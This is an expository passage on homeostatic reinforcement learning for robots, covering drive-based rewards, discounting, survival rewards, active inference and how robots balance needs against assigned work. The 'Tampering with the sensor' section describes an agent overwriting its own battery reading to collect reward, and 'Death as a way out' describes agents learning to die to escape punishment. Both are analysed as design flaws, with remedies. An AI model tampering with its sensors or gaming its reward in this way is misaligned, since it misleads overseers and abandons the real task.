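An outcome that raises the drive earns a negative reward. With n = 4 and m = 3, the robot's drive at a charge deviation of 4 and a heat deviation of 2 is the cube root of 256 + 16, or about 6.48. Recharging by 2 units lowers it to the cube root of 16 + 16, about 3.17, so the reward is about 3.30. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Deviations (charge, heat) | What the robot does | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
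|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | Recharges by 2 | 6.48 | 3.17 | 3.30 |
| 4, 2 | Cools by 2 | 6.48 | 6.35 | 0.13 |
| 2, 2 | Recharges by 2 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 0.65 |
| 4, 0 | Recharges by 2 | 6.35 | 2.52 | 3.83 |
| 0, 2 | Cools by 2 | 2.52 | 0 | 2.52 |

The same amount of charge earns about five times as much reward at a deviation of 4 as at a deviation of 2. Similarly, rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it. A large need also reduces the reward for meeting a smaller one. Cooling earns a reward of 2.52 when the battery is at its setpoint, but only 0.13 when the battery is low. As biological examples, Keramati and Gutkin note that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and calcium deficiency reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

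These effects depend on the exponents. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1 (the 2025 review swaps the two letters). Because n is larger than m, the drive rises more and more steeply away from the setpoint. The mth root makes the reward for meeting one need depend on the other needs. If m were 1, the drive would be a plain sum, the heat term would cancel when the robot subtracted one drive from the other, and the reward for recharging would be the same however hot the motor was.

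The steepening curve also makes the agent cautious. When the deviations are 4 and 0, a guaranteed recharge of 2 earns a reward of 3.83. A coin toss between a recharge of 4 and nothing gives the same recharge on average, but its expected reward is half of 6.35, or about 3.17. When Keramati and Gutkin simulated a choice between two compartments that supplied the same amount on average, the agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

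A recharge that overshoots the setpoint earns less than one that reaches it exactly. From a deviation of 4, a recharge of 6 overshoots by 2 and earns the same 3.83 as a recharge of 2. Earlier models multiplied the size of an outcome by the degree of deprivation, so their rewards rose without limit as the outcome grew. An experimenter could test the two kinds of model against each other by offering a slightly deprived animal larger and larger portions.

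Drive reduction comes from the psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory of motivation dominated the 1940s and 1950s. Critics objected that people work for money, which reduces no bodily need. Reinforcement learning resolves much of this difficulty, because the learner comes to value whatever predicts food, including a coin or a signal light.

### Why later rewards must count for less

An agent that maximises this reward will keep its internal state stable only if it discounts the future. The reason is simple arithmetic. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drives that follow. Without discounting, the rewards along a path add up to

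(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{w−1} − D_w) = D₀ − D_w.

Everything in between cancels. Take a single variable with n = m = 1, so that the drive equals the deviation. A robot whose deviation goes from 4 to 2 to 0 earns 2 + 2 = 4. One whose deviation goes from 4 to 8 to 0 earns −4 + 8 = 4, although it came within two units of a flat battery. A discount factor of 0.9 separates the two paths:

4 → 2 → 0 earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8

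4 → 8 → 0 earns −4 + 0.9 × 8 = 3.2.

More generally, for a path that ends at the setpoint, the discounted rewards add up to

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1. The path with the most reward is therefore the one with the smallest discounted sum of drives. Keramati and Gutkin call this the equivalence of reward seeking and physiological stability. At γ = 1 the second term vanishes, so the equivalence no longer holds.

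They also suggest that this is why animals discount the future. The proof supports only the weaker claim that an agent needs to discount if its reward is the fall in drive. An agent that minimised the sum of its drives would prefer the safer path without discounting, since the drives after the start add up to 2 on that path and 8 on the other.

The formula also prevents a robot from gaining reward by draining its battery on purpose and then recharging. Going from 0 to 2 and back earns −2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2, a net loss. If the builder rewarded recharging but forgot to penalise running down, the same loop would earn 1.8 every time, and the robot would learn to drain its battery.

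The discount factor also has to suit the length of a time step. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second with γ = 0.9 gives a reward ten seconds away less than a billionth of its full weight, so it has no reason to cross the room to a charger. With γ = 0.999, the same reward keeps about 82 per cent of its weight.

### Acting before the deviation comes

A thermostat reacts to an existing error, but animals often act earlier. For example, they release insulin before a meal and shiver at a signal that predicts cold. Hull's theory could not explain this, because shivering when body temperature is still normal moves the animal away from its setpoint.

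Keramati and Gutkin tested their model on an experiment in which rats received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. A distinctive cue came before each injection. The drop in temperature was clear on the first day but had gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves at the cue.

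In the simulation, an agent saw the cue and chose between starting a warming response and doing nothing. Ethanol followed an hour later in either case. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of all changes in drive over the next 24 hours. Warming early raised drive slightly at first, because it pushed the temperature above the setpoint, but it then offset most of the temperature drop caused by the ethanol. On average across 500 agents, the warming response became steadily more common. When the ethanol stopped, the agents overheated, as the rats had.

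The simulated agent had only two options, and one of them was the right response. The simulation therefore shows that drive-based rewards can select an anticipatory action, but not that an agent would invent one. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that animals can learn voluntary anticipatory actions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold. In a rival theory, the body shifts its setpoints ahead of demand, and anticipation is a reflex.

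The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues extends the point about anticipation to cases where an agent does better by first moving away from a setpoint. An infected animal develops a fever, which takes its temperature away from the setpoint but helps to clear the infection, so the total error over time is smaller. The two-need robot faces a milder version of this problem because it has to heat its motor to reach the charger, and it would never set off if it maximised only its next reward.

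Yoshida and colleagues also restate the problem in terms of control theory. The cost function depends only on the internal state, while most actions change the external state, so the agent has to control its internal state indirectly, by going to places that have what it needs. If the designer knows how both states behave, standard methods can calculate the best policy without learning. More often, the designer knows the robot's body well but knows very little about its surroundings. For such cases, the reviewers suggest giving the agent a model of its battery and having it learn only about the world.

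*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) uses the control approach, with a cost function that combines homeostatic errors and a penalty for moving. In its simulations, agents planned ahead when resources were sparse.

### Comparing definitions of reward

The fall in drive is not the only possible reward. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, objected that most earlier builders of survival agents had made up their rewards by hand, with no guarantee that the rewards would lead to survival. Yoshida started from the probability of surviving the next time step and used its logarithm as the reward:

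r = ln P(alive at the next step | current state).

The probability of surviving a hundred steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step. Logarithms turn products into sums, so adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives a total that is high when long-term survival is likely. Yoshida proved that maximising the expected total raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability.

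In the experiment, an agent lived on a grid of nine squares with one food object and one poison object, and did not know which was which. Its battery lost 1 point per step and gained 5 from food. The chance of surviving a step was exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), where E is the battery level, and eating poison halved this chance. The reward was the logarithm of the chance, so it was 0 at a level of 60, −0.4 at 40 and −1.6 at 20, and it was never positive, even for eating. Agents that acted at random could not survive longer than 25 steps. The learning agent lived much longer, kept its battery near 60, and ate no poison in the typical test run.

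Apart from the poison, this reward is a negative squared deviation, so starting from survival produces something very like a drive. It still depends on the designer's judgement, because Yoshida chose the 60 and the 1000. But a builder can estimate a survival curve by observing how often robots fail at each battery level, whereas no obvious experiment would measure the exponents of a drive.

Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared reward definitions from earlier studies on a simulated body that had to control its movements continuously. The difference in drive performed best, probably because agents learn faster from it. Suppose a robot's drive falls from 4 to 2 when it recharges. If its reward is minus its current drive, it receives −2 even though it did the right thing, and it has to learn that other actions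 would have earned less. If its reward is the difference in drive, it receives +2 at once. The formula for R implies that both definitions favour the same behaviour over an endless life, but an agent may learn that behaviour much sooner from the difference.

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete worked design. A simulated four-legged robot with eight joints needs two nutrients, which it gets from red and blue balls. Both nutrients have a setpoint of 0, and the robot dies if either goes below −1 or above 1. In the basic version each level falls by 0.00015 per step, at 20 steps a second, so a robot that starts at the setpoint and eats nothing dies after about five and a half minutes. One ball adds 0.1, which replaces what the robot loses in 33 seconds.

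The reward is 100 times the fall in squared distance from the setpoint, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. A red ball earns 9 when the red nutrient is at −0.5, but only 1 when it is at −0.1. In Keramati and Gutkin's notation, squared distance means n = 2 and m = 1, so hunger for one nutrient does not reduce the reward for the other. The posture and effort penalties are meant to make training easier, so the reward does not depend on homeostasis alone.

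Earlier studies had mostly used small problems like Yoshida's grid. In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) worked on scaling the method to rich sensory input and continuous movement. According to the 2025 review, the method now works with camera images and on real robots.

### Setpoints that mislead

The drive formula accepts any setpoint, including one the robot can never reach. Suppose the builder sets the target motor temperature below room temperature, so that the heat deviation never falls below 2. This permanent error also shrinks the rewards for meeting other needs. With n = 4 and m = 3, the reward for recharging from a charge deviation of 2 to 0 is 2.52 when the heat deviation is 0, but only 0.65, about a quarter as much, when the heat deviation is 2.

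Setpoints that are too easy to reach cause a different problem. A robot whose setpoint is a full battery does best by never leaving the charger, since every trip raises its drive. Even with a setpoint of 60 per cent, it has no reason to go further than the nearest socket. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that depend on a regulatory system, and leaves out the rewards of novelty and social contact.

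A builder can also move a setpoint by accident. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food. With a squared drive and one variable, they show that the bonus has the same effect as moving the setpoint from h* to

h* + T/(2K),

where K is the amount of nutrient. Simulated agents that started out hungry ate normal food until they reached the setpoint. With tasty food of the same nutritional content, they settled above it. An engineer who adds a bonus of 4 each time the robot recharges by 2 units has made the same change, because 4/(2 × 2) = 1. The robot will now behave as if its setpoint were 65 per cent instead of 60.

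### Tampering with the sensor

The robot calculates its reward from its sensor readings, which may differ from the true state of its body. Animals have a similar weakness. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered the water instead. For one group, the water went into the mouth, and those animals switched keys. For the other group, the same amount went through a tube into the stomach, and those animals never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst.

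Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that the brain estimates the value of food and drink from taste and feel, before digestion. The estimate makes fast learning possible, but it can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. Other evidence suggests that the later effects on the body matter too. The 2025 review cites a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

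A software agent might go further and overwrite the sensor reading. At deviations of 4 and 0, changing the stored charge to 60 per cent would immediately earn 6.35, the same reward as a full recharge. If the charger is three steps away, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the reward for actually recharging to about 4.63. The discounting that keeps the robot stable therefore makes tampering more attractive, and the robot would run flat while its sensor showed the ideal charge. A builder can use a strict boundary to keep the sensor out of reach of the agent's actions. A second, independent measurement of the battery would also help.

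Sensors can also mislead an agent simply because they are noisy. Yoshida assumed that an agent loses no information when it senses its own body. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, assume that the brain has to infer an injury from noisy signals. Their simulated patient assigns a probability b to being injured. Strenuous activity gives a reward of 100 if the patient is healthy and −400 if the patient is injured. Rest gives 100 if the patient is injured and −100 if the patient is healthy. A patient who had to choose immediately should be active only if b is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

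The patient can also test the injury, for instance by putting weight on a leg, which carries a penalty of 4 if the leg is still injured. Starting from a belief of 0.5 that the leg was injured, the simulated patient tested repeatedly until it was sure enough to decide. When Mahajan and colleagues raised the penalty to 16, a patient who had healed often preferred to wait, which provided little information, so the false belief that the leg was still injured lasted longer. They propose this as one route to chronic pain. A robot that stays parked because a faulty reading suggests a damaged motor could get stuck in the same way, since only driving would reveal that the motor works.

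### Death as a way out

Training programs usually end an episode when the agent dies, and nothing after that point affects the score, so dying can score better than surviving. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the current drive, and a robot is stuck at a drive of 8. With γ = 0.9, staying alive gives a total reward of −8/(1 − 0.9) = −80. Running the battery flat on the next step gives −10 and nothing afterwards, so a learner that maximises reward will choose to die.

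Using the decrease in drive as the reward avoids this case, because staying at a drive of 8 now earns 0, while dying at 10 earns −2. But this reward fails for deaths that do not involve the listed variables. If the robot is at both setpoints and falls down the stairs, its drive is 0 before the fall and 0 when the episode ends, so the fall earns 0. By the formula for R, living on from the setpoints can never earn more than 0 in total, and it earns less as soon as the battery runs down a little. The robot therefore earns at least as much by falling as by living on.

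The remedy is to give death a large enough penalty. With n = 4 and m = 3, the two-need robot's drive cannot exceed about 27.1 while it is alive. If it could otherwise live indefinitely, a penalty of 28 would always make living the better choice.

Yoshida's survival reward has a related gap. The proof concerns trajectories of a fixed length, on which an agent cannot escape later punishment by dying, but the experiment ended each episode at death. The agent still learned to survive in that small world. In a larger one with long spells of unavoidable hardship, the designer would have to check that the agent doesn't learn to die early to escape punishment.

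An agent that learns by trial and error also has to survive while it learns. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agents learn to avoid extreme states without visiting them. In their simulation, agents started 30 units from the setpoint and moved one unit at a time. An agent that wanders at random is unlikely to take many steps in the same wrong direction, and each wrong step makes it less likely to repeat the mistake. On average the agents returned to the setpoint, but the largest deviation among 100,000 agents was 61, about twice the starting deviation. The simulation had no fatal limit, and a limit of 60 would have killed at least one agent.

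### Preferences in place of rewards

Active inference, which applies Friston's free energy principle to the design of agents, uses no rewards. The designer specifies which sensor readings the agent should expect, and the agent acts to obtain them. Lee and colleagues interpret these preferred readings as setpoints.

The two approaches are closer than they sound. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the probability of finding an organism in internal state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)). It follows that

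surprise = −ln p(H) = D(H) + a constant,

and the constant disappears when one subtracts one state's surprise from another's. In the two-need robot, a charge deviation of 4 has a drive of 6.35, which makes that state about 570 times less probable than the setpoint. A fall in drive and a fall in surprise are then the same thing.

"Probable" here has to mean probable for a healthy robot of this kind, not for the individual machine. Otherwise, a robot that had spent a year with a flat battery would come to prefer having a flat battery. Evolution has shaped the range of normal states in organisms, but a robot's designer has to specify it, much as with a setpoint.

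An active inference robot has a model of how hidden states produce its sensor readings and how its actions change those states. At each step, it updates its beliefs about its battery, its motor and the room. It gives more weight to sensors it estimates to be more reliable, which Lee and colleagues call precision weighting. Then it chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

Expected free energy counts what the robot would learn, so it provides a reason to explore that drives alone do not. Suppose the robot thinks the charger is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the hall. A look through the kitchen door would reveal which, and that information is worth ln 2, or about 0.69. If the robot were already 95 per cent sure, the same look would be worth only about 0.20. The robot can weigh a look through the door against a small recharge because surprise and information share a unit.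 The designer still influences the balance, since sharper preferences make information count for less.

Keramati and Gutkin also point out that their agent cannot regulate itself without calculating a reward, whereas reward is redundant in active inference. They add that an active inference agent depends on approximations to probability theory that may be poor, while theirs depends on the strengths and weaknesses of whichever learning algorithm it uses. They also value their approach's connection with decades of experiments on how animals learn from reward. The 2025 review suggests that drive-based agents could use curiosity methods developed elsewhere, by adding rewards for unexplored states and prediction errors, which would reduce the advantage of active inference in exploration.

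Enactivists accept that active inference can be useful for analysing data, but deny that the free energy principle explains what makes something an autonomous agent. One of their objections is to the comparison, made by Friston and others, between a Markov blanket and a cell's membrane. A cell has to make its membrane and keep repairing it, whereas a Markov blanket is a pattern of statistical dependence that a system can have without doing anything to produce it. For example, the robot's charging contacts satisfy the equation for a Markov blanket even though they were made in a factory.

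Their objection that organisms develop, and so do not keep returning to the same states, applies to a drive with fixed setpoints as much as to fixed preferences. States that are normal for a tadpole would be fatal for some adult frogs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest letting setpoints change with experience, but they also see a danger in this. An adapting setpoint could explain drug tolerance and addiction, because the body comes to need what it has repeatedly received.

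## Choosing between competing needs and assigned work

An agent with several needs has to decide which one to serve first. Tyrrell (1993) gives the example of a zebra that is short of both food and water and can see a predator nearby. It can graze, walk to the water hole or stand still, but it can't do all three at once. Maes, in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, calls this the problem of action selection. A drive formula like that of the two-variable robot scores each outcome, but the robot still has to turn these scores into behaviour, which is hardest when the things it needs are in different places.

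### Two needs in two places

*Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) describes work from the 1990s by Emmet Spier and the animal behaviour researcher David McFarland on agents that depend on two resources. They represented the agent as a point in a space with one axis for each internal variable. The point moves inside a "lethal hull", which is the edge of the viability zone. A routine such as feeding, travelling, drinking and travelling back traces a loop in this space, which they called a basic cycle. If each loop ends closer to the hull than it began, the routine will eventually kill the agent, even if each step looks sensible.

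The obvious rule, "serve the largest need", can produce such a loop. Suppose a robot gets one resource at station A and the other at station B, and dies when either deficit reaches 10. Each trip between the stations costs one unit of each variable, and feeding takes no time. The robot checks its needs after every unit and leaves unless the need it is serving is still the larger one. The table follows it through one round trip, with the deficit for A's resource first:

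| | Leaves after one unit | Stays for five units |
|---|---|---|
| Start at A | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| After feeding at A | 5, 6 | 1, 6 |
| On arrival at B | 6, 7 | 2, 7 |
| After feeding at B | 6, 6 | 2, 2 |
| Back at A | 7, 7 | 3, 3 |

The robot that leaves after one unit loses two units of each variable for every one it gains, and dies on its fourth round trip. If it stayed for two units it would break even, and if it stayed for five it would get close to its setpoints within one round trip. The rule "serve the largest need" fails because it ignores what the robot loses while travelling. In simulations that Spier and McFarland ran in 1997, it was one of the two worst of five rules, judging by Wawerla's reading of their graphs.

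An agent is self-sufficient if it can meet all its essential needs at every moment over a long period in a given environment. A solar-powered robot in the Arctic summer is self-sufficient without making any decisions, whereas a person on Mars without a spacesuit is not self-sufficient. By contrast, McFarland called an agent autonomous if its motivation and cognition are organised so that outsiders cannot learn enough about it to control it. Wawerla illustrates the difference with the Mars Exploration Rovers, which collected their own solar energy but moved only when mission control told them to.

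McFarland's standard is stricter than requiring a robot to choose goals based on its needs, because an owner who has read the robot's program may be able to control it even if its needs determine what it does. Wawerla argues that a high degree of autonomy requires self-sufficiency, since whoever refuels a robot has some control over it. Depending on others for energy does give them some control over an agent, but the agent can still choose its own goals.

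### Fixed thresholds

Most robots recharge when the battery falls below a set level. An engineer can write this rule in one line and easily see why the robot turned back, and the robot needs only a battery gauge. But the right level depends on how far away the charger is and what the robot would otherwise be doing. In *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) cite their earlier work on a simulated surveying task, in which a threshold that adapted to the situation gave a higher work rate than a fixed one, and a method that maximised the rate directly beat both by a large margin.

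Two thresholds can also require opposite actions. Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, tested a design for handling such conflicts, called CogSis. Their small wheeled robot runs a simulation of a flock moving between two attractors, one for battery charge and one for temperature. As a need grows, its attractor pulls harder, and the share of the flock near each attractor determines what the robot looks for. A small associative memory links each need to a lamp colour. If the charge rises while the robot is under a blue lamp, the robot will later look for blue light when its charge is low.

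For the comparison, Stovold and colleagues replaced the flock with fixed thresholds and left everything else the same. They also switched off further learning, and simulated the charge and temperature readings so that a flat battery wouldn't destroy the data. In the easier test, the robot charged under a blue lamp, and its task was to warm itself under a red one. It lasted the full 29 minutes in four of six runs with the flock, but never more than 10 minutes with thresholds (the column headings in the published table appear to be swapped).

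In the harder test, the same lamp provided both charge and heat, and too much heat was fatal. Each time step under the lamp added 0.3 units of charge and 1.3 of heat, and each step away removed 0.1 of charge and 0.8 of heat. If these gains and losses alternate, the robot has to spend at least 25 per cent of its time under the lamp to stay charged, and no more than about 38 per cent to avoid steadily building up heat. The robot with the flock failed in 1 of 13 runs, and the robot with thresholds in 6 of 13. The difference in survival times was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

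This is decent evidence against the one pair of thresholds tested. The robot with thresholds began to flee the lamp at a temperature of 25, although it failed only at 55, and a less cautious setting might have let it charge for longer. The experiment also can't show which feature of the flock helped. The flock responds to needs by degrees, but it also has momentum, because each simulated agent heads for a point ahead of it and updates that point only every 25 time steps, and momentum alone would stop a robot from switching behaviors too often.

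### Weighing need against opportunity

Spier and McFarland's own solution was to multiply each need by the chance of meeting it. The agent goes for resource A rather than B if

d_A × r_A × k_A > d_B × r_B × k_B,

where d is the deficit, r is how available the resource is, and k is how quickly the agent can consume it. Soup has a higher k for someone with a spoon than for someone with chopsticks. The rule follows from an older analysis by Richard Sibly and McFarland, who assumed that the cost of a deficit rises with its square.

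On real robots, McFarland and Spier combined r and k into a single "cue" based on the current sensor readings. In the two-station example, suppose a station's cue is 1 when the robot is there and 0.2 when it is at the other station. With both deficits at 6, station A scores 6 and station B scores 1.2. The robot feeds until A's score drops below 1.2, which takes five units. The robot stays longer without a separate rule telling it to, because the cue gives more weight to a resource within reach than to one a trip away.

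Multiplying the need by the cue causes a problem when a resource is out of sight. The cue is then zero, which makes the product zero, so a starving robot that can't see a charger would never look for one. Spier added a small "ambient cue" that never drops to zero and represents confidence that the resource exists somewhere. This makes the robot search, but the designer has to decide how large the ambient cue should be.

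The product rule did very well in the 1997 simulations, which varied the range of the agent's sensors and the layout of the resources. Only one other method beat it, and only when 20 resources were scattered and the agent's sensors had a short range. That method calculated the cost of each option and took the nearest resource if the preferred one was out of sight. As Wawerla points out, always taking the nearest resource also worked remarkably well. This simpler rule may be enough for a robot whose resources are plentiful and well mixed.

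Wawerla and Vaughan object that the product rule reacts only to the present and doesn't plan for the time and energy that switching takes. The cue partly accounts for these if it weakens with distance, as in the example. But the product has no term for the fatal limit. If feeding took time, the robot could stay at A until its other deficit was too large for it to reach B alive.

A related design lets the needs suppress one another. In *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (2022), each need has its own population of simulated neurons. The further an internal variable is from its setpoint, the more strongly its population fires and inhibits the other, until one dominates and steers the agent. Such competition seems to occur in the hypothalamus, the brain region that monitors many bodily needs. A population may stay dominant after its need has been met, so one version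 briefly inhibits both populations at that point so that the other can take over.

The simulated agent had to stay warm and hydrated while the warm part of its arena gradually shrank away from the water. Over 50 runs, its path followed the shrinking warm area. The task was easier than a real search because the agent could steer by smooth gradients across the arena.

Guerrero-Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2024), in *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots*, used a model of the same type to reproduce how desert lizards regulate themselves. Lizards control their body temperature largely by moving between warm and cool places, so warming up competes with their other needs. The artificial lizard had to balance temperature with energy, hydration, security and mating. It did better than a control agent that could not sense its internal state, on three measures: how close the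 variables stayed to their setpoints, how evenly the agent served its needs, and how large its errors were overall. This is a weak test, because an agent that cannot sense thirst drinks only by chance. Comparing the model with thresholds or the product rule would have been a better test of the design.

Guerrero-Rosado and colleagues also built a "cautious" lizard that puts security above its other needs. Designers of household robots may want a similar ranking, because a robot that weighs all its needs against each other will eventually give up some safety for a good enough chance to charge.

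### Hormone-like signals

With thresholds or products, a robot chooses one activity at a time, whereas a hormone can change many activities at once, as adrenaline does when it speeds up the heart and releases sugar from the liver. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* (Valenzo, Ciria and colleagues, 2022) reviews several robots that imitate this. In one by Patricia Vargas and colleagues, a change inside or outside the robot makes it produce a simulated hormone. The hormone changes the strength of the inputs to the robot's neural network, which makes the robot carry out a particular task. When the task is complete, the robot stops producing the hormone.

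Renan Moioli and colleagues used two such hormones, for fatigue and hunger, to coordinate a robot's three networks. The robot explores and avoids obstacles by default. It looks for a light when the fatigue hormone is high and for a black stripe on the floor when its battery is low. The researchers evolved each network separately beforehand, so the hormones don't create these skills.

Separate networks may not be necessary. In *Homeostatic robot control using simple neuromodulatory techniques*, Finnis trained a single network to produce two behaviours and used one global signal to shift between them. On a robot with a homeostatic task, intermediate levels of the signal produced useful intermediate behaviour, which a simple switch between the two behaviours can't produce.

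Hormones also decay gradually. One that loses 5 per cent of its level per time step still has about 60 per cent left after ten steps, so the robot persists with a task even if its sensor readings fluctuate. But the remaining hormone can also keep the robot at the charger after a more urgent need has arisen. Such faults are hard to trace because the hormone acts on many connections at once and no single line of the program determines the robot's choice.

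### One learned policy

A designer can train one neural network to turn sensor readings directly into movements instead of building a selector. *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2024) scaled up this approach with deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error. The agent controls a simulated body through continuous movements. It senses the outside world, its own posture and its internal state (Yoshida, 2025). Its reward is the fall in drive, which again did best among the reward definitions the researchers compared.

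Yoshida and colleagues built two test environments. In both, the trained agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state, without programmed rules for switching. When the researchers also gave an agent camera images, what stood out to it visually reflected what mattered for survival in its environment. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues add that whole-body movement emerged as a side effect of homeostasis, because the agent had to move to get food.

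Such a policy can learn how long to stay at each station. Leaving after one unit leads to larger deficits later, so training with a suitable discount factor makes this behaviour less likely. The designer does not have to choose a cue or a threshold. However, training takes a long time, simulated agents can die many times during it, and the resulting network's choices are hard to inspect.

Designers can still steer the policy through the body and the reward. In the nutrition study by Yoshida and colleagues, which used the four-legged robot with two nutrients, the researchers borrowed a test from biology. They asked what an animal does when its only food contains the wrong mix. Suppose it needs 10 units each of red and blue nutrient, but its food contains twice as much red as blue. Biologists have described three compromises:

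- Getting as close as possible to the target overall, which here means eating 12 red and 6 blue.
- Making the excess of one equal to the shortage of the other, which means eating about 13.3 red and 6.7 blue.
- Ignoring the excess and getting enough blue, which means eating 20 red and 10 blue.

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns with the same reward by changing the simulated metabolism. For example, the agent balanced excess against shortage when its body could convert a surplus of one nutrient into the other. Changing the weight of each need in the reward also shifted long-term intake predictably. An owner could use these weights to make a robot favour cooling over charging without programming new behaviour.

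There is some evidence against using one network for every need. *Modularity Benefits Reinforcement Learning Agents With Competing Homeostatic Drives* compares a single network with a set of learners that each regulate one variable and propose actions to a common decision process. The 2025 review describes a later study by the same group, in which this modular design was more efficient in complex environments. One likely reason is that a learner that handles only water doesn't have to relearn anything when the food moves.

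An agent that behaves optimally may appear to have a built-in selector even when it has none. In the simulations of *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, the optimal behaviour broke down into a few simple policies, each serving one need, and the agent's internal state determined which one it followed. When resources were sparse, the agent stocked up on one variable before seeking another. A change in setpoint could make it switch suddenly to a quite different routine, so engineers should retest a robot after any setpoint change, even one that seems minor.

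### Hunger and exploration

An agent also has to decide when to rely on the sources it knows and when to look for better ones. Hunger can help set this balance, as it does in fruit flies, which explore less when starved. This makes sense if exploring is risky, because a well-fed animal is more likely to survive a failed search.

The two-variable robot can do the same with simple arithmetic. It has to turn back at 25 per cent charge, so it can use 35 percentage points to explore if it starts with 60 per cent, but only 5 if it starts with 30. However, hunger is a reason to return to a familiar source only while that source is still there. If somebody has removed the charger, a low battery is a reason to search.

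Having several needs makes the problem harder. The 2025 review points out that an agent that has found water but no food has to exploit the water while exploring for food. It suggests starting from existing methods for efficient exploration, though these would probably need modification because the value of a resource depends on the agent's internal state.

Robots already have the simplest version of need-driven exploration. Moioli's robot explores until one of its hormones rises, and the CogSis robot wanders when neither need is pressing. A finer adjustment could build on a rule from ecology that Wawerla describes, in which a forager tries a different patch with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. A designer could let ε shrink as the battery runs down. However, the best value of ε also depends on the environment, and a well-known simulation of such rules charged nothing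 for moving between patches, which is the very cost that kills the robot in the two-station example. The full problem, with several needs and only some of the sources known, remains open. (Curiosity can also be a goal in its own right, whatever the agent's needs.)

### Time left for the job

Most robots also have work to do for somebody else. McFarland and Spier treat this work as one more deficit, which competes with the need for energy and grows while the robot neglects it. Such a robot has designed needs (grade 3 on the scale of autonomy), although its owner decides how much weight the work gets. Wawerla and Vaughan treat recharging purely as a means of doing more work, so recharging is a chosen subgoal (grade 2). They state that the owner wants the most value from the work and does not care how long the robot lasts.

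Their example is a simulated robot with a 2.8 ampere-hour battery. It draws 2 amperes while driving and 4 while working, charges at 2 amperes, and takes 85 seconds to drive each way between the charger and the job. A full charge takes 84 minutes. After setting aside enough energy for both trips, the robot can work for about 41 minutes, or 32 per cent of the whole cycle. A bigger battery would barely help, because each minute of work uses as much charge as the robot takes in over two minutes, so the share can never exceed a third. Faster charging helps much more, as the last row of this table shows:

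| Charging | Work per cycle | Share of time at work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes at 2 amperes | 3.6 minutes | 22 per cent |
| 20 minutes at 2 amperes | 8.6 minutes | 27 per cent |
| 84 minutes at 2 amperes (full) | 41 minutes | 32 per cent |
| 21 minutes at 8 amperes (full) | 41 minutes | 63 per cent |

Short charges waste time on travel, just as short meals did in the two-station example. But a full charge can take too long, because work may be worth more if the robot does it sooner. Wawerla and Vaughan multiply the value of work by 0.9997 for every second of delay, so it halves about every 39 minutes. For a one-off job, their formula gives a best charging time of about 48 minutes. For a job that the robot returns to repeatedly, starting with an empty battery, the best charging time is about 20 minutes. The robot then spends less of its time working than it would with full charges, but the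 total value of its work is about 80 per cent higher.

Wawerla and Vaughan also conclude that the robot should either stop work with just enough energy to reach the charger, which is under 2 per cent of its battery in their example, or not leave to recharge at all. If the work loses value fast enough, as in a rescue, the owner gains most from a robot that works until its battery is flat, which a robot that put its own needs first would refuse to do. They assume that the robot docks reliably and that its battery charges and discharges at a steady rate, so a real robot would need a larger reserve.

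For less urgent work, the owner can make up for charging time by buying more robots. Keeping one robot working around the clock takes four robots if they charge fully at 2 amperes, or two if they can charge at 8 amperes.

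## Letting the agent invent goals beyond its needs

A robot that has charged its battery, cooled its motor and finished its owner's work has no reason to do anything more. Its drive is zero, and crossing the room would only raise it. Animals stay active even when their needs are met. Well-fed animals play, for example, which hunger can't explain. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, cite experiments in which mice sought highly variable sensory stimulation whether or not they could learn from it. The preference persisted, and even grew, once the mice knew what to expect.

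Researchers call such motives intrinsic. Some are based on prediction and reward an agent for encountering things it cannot yet predict, while others are based on control and reward it for mastering problems it has set itself.

### The autotelic loop

An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates its own goals and learns to reach them. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair

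g = (z_g, R_g),

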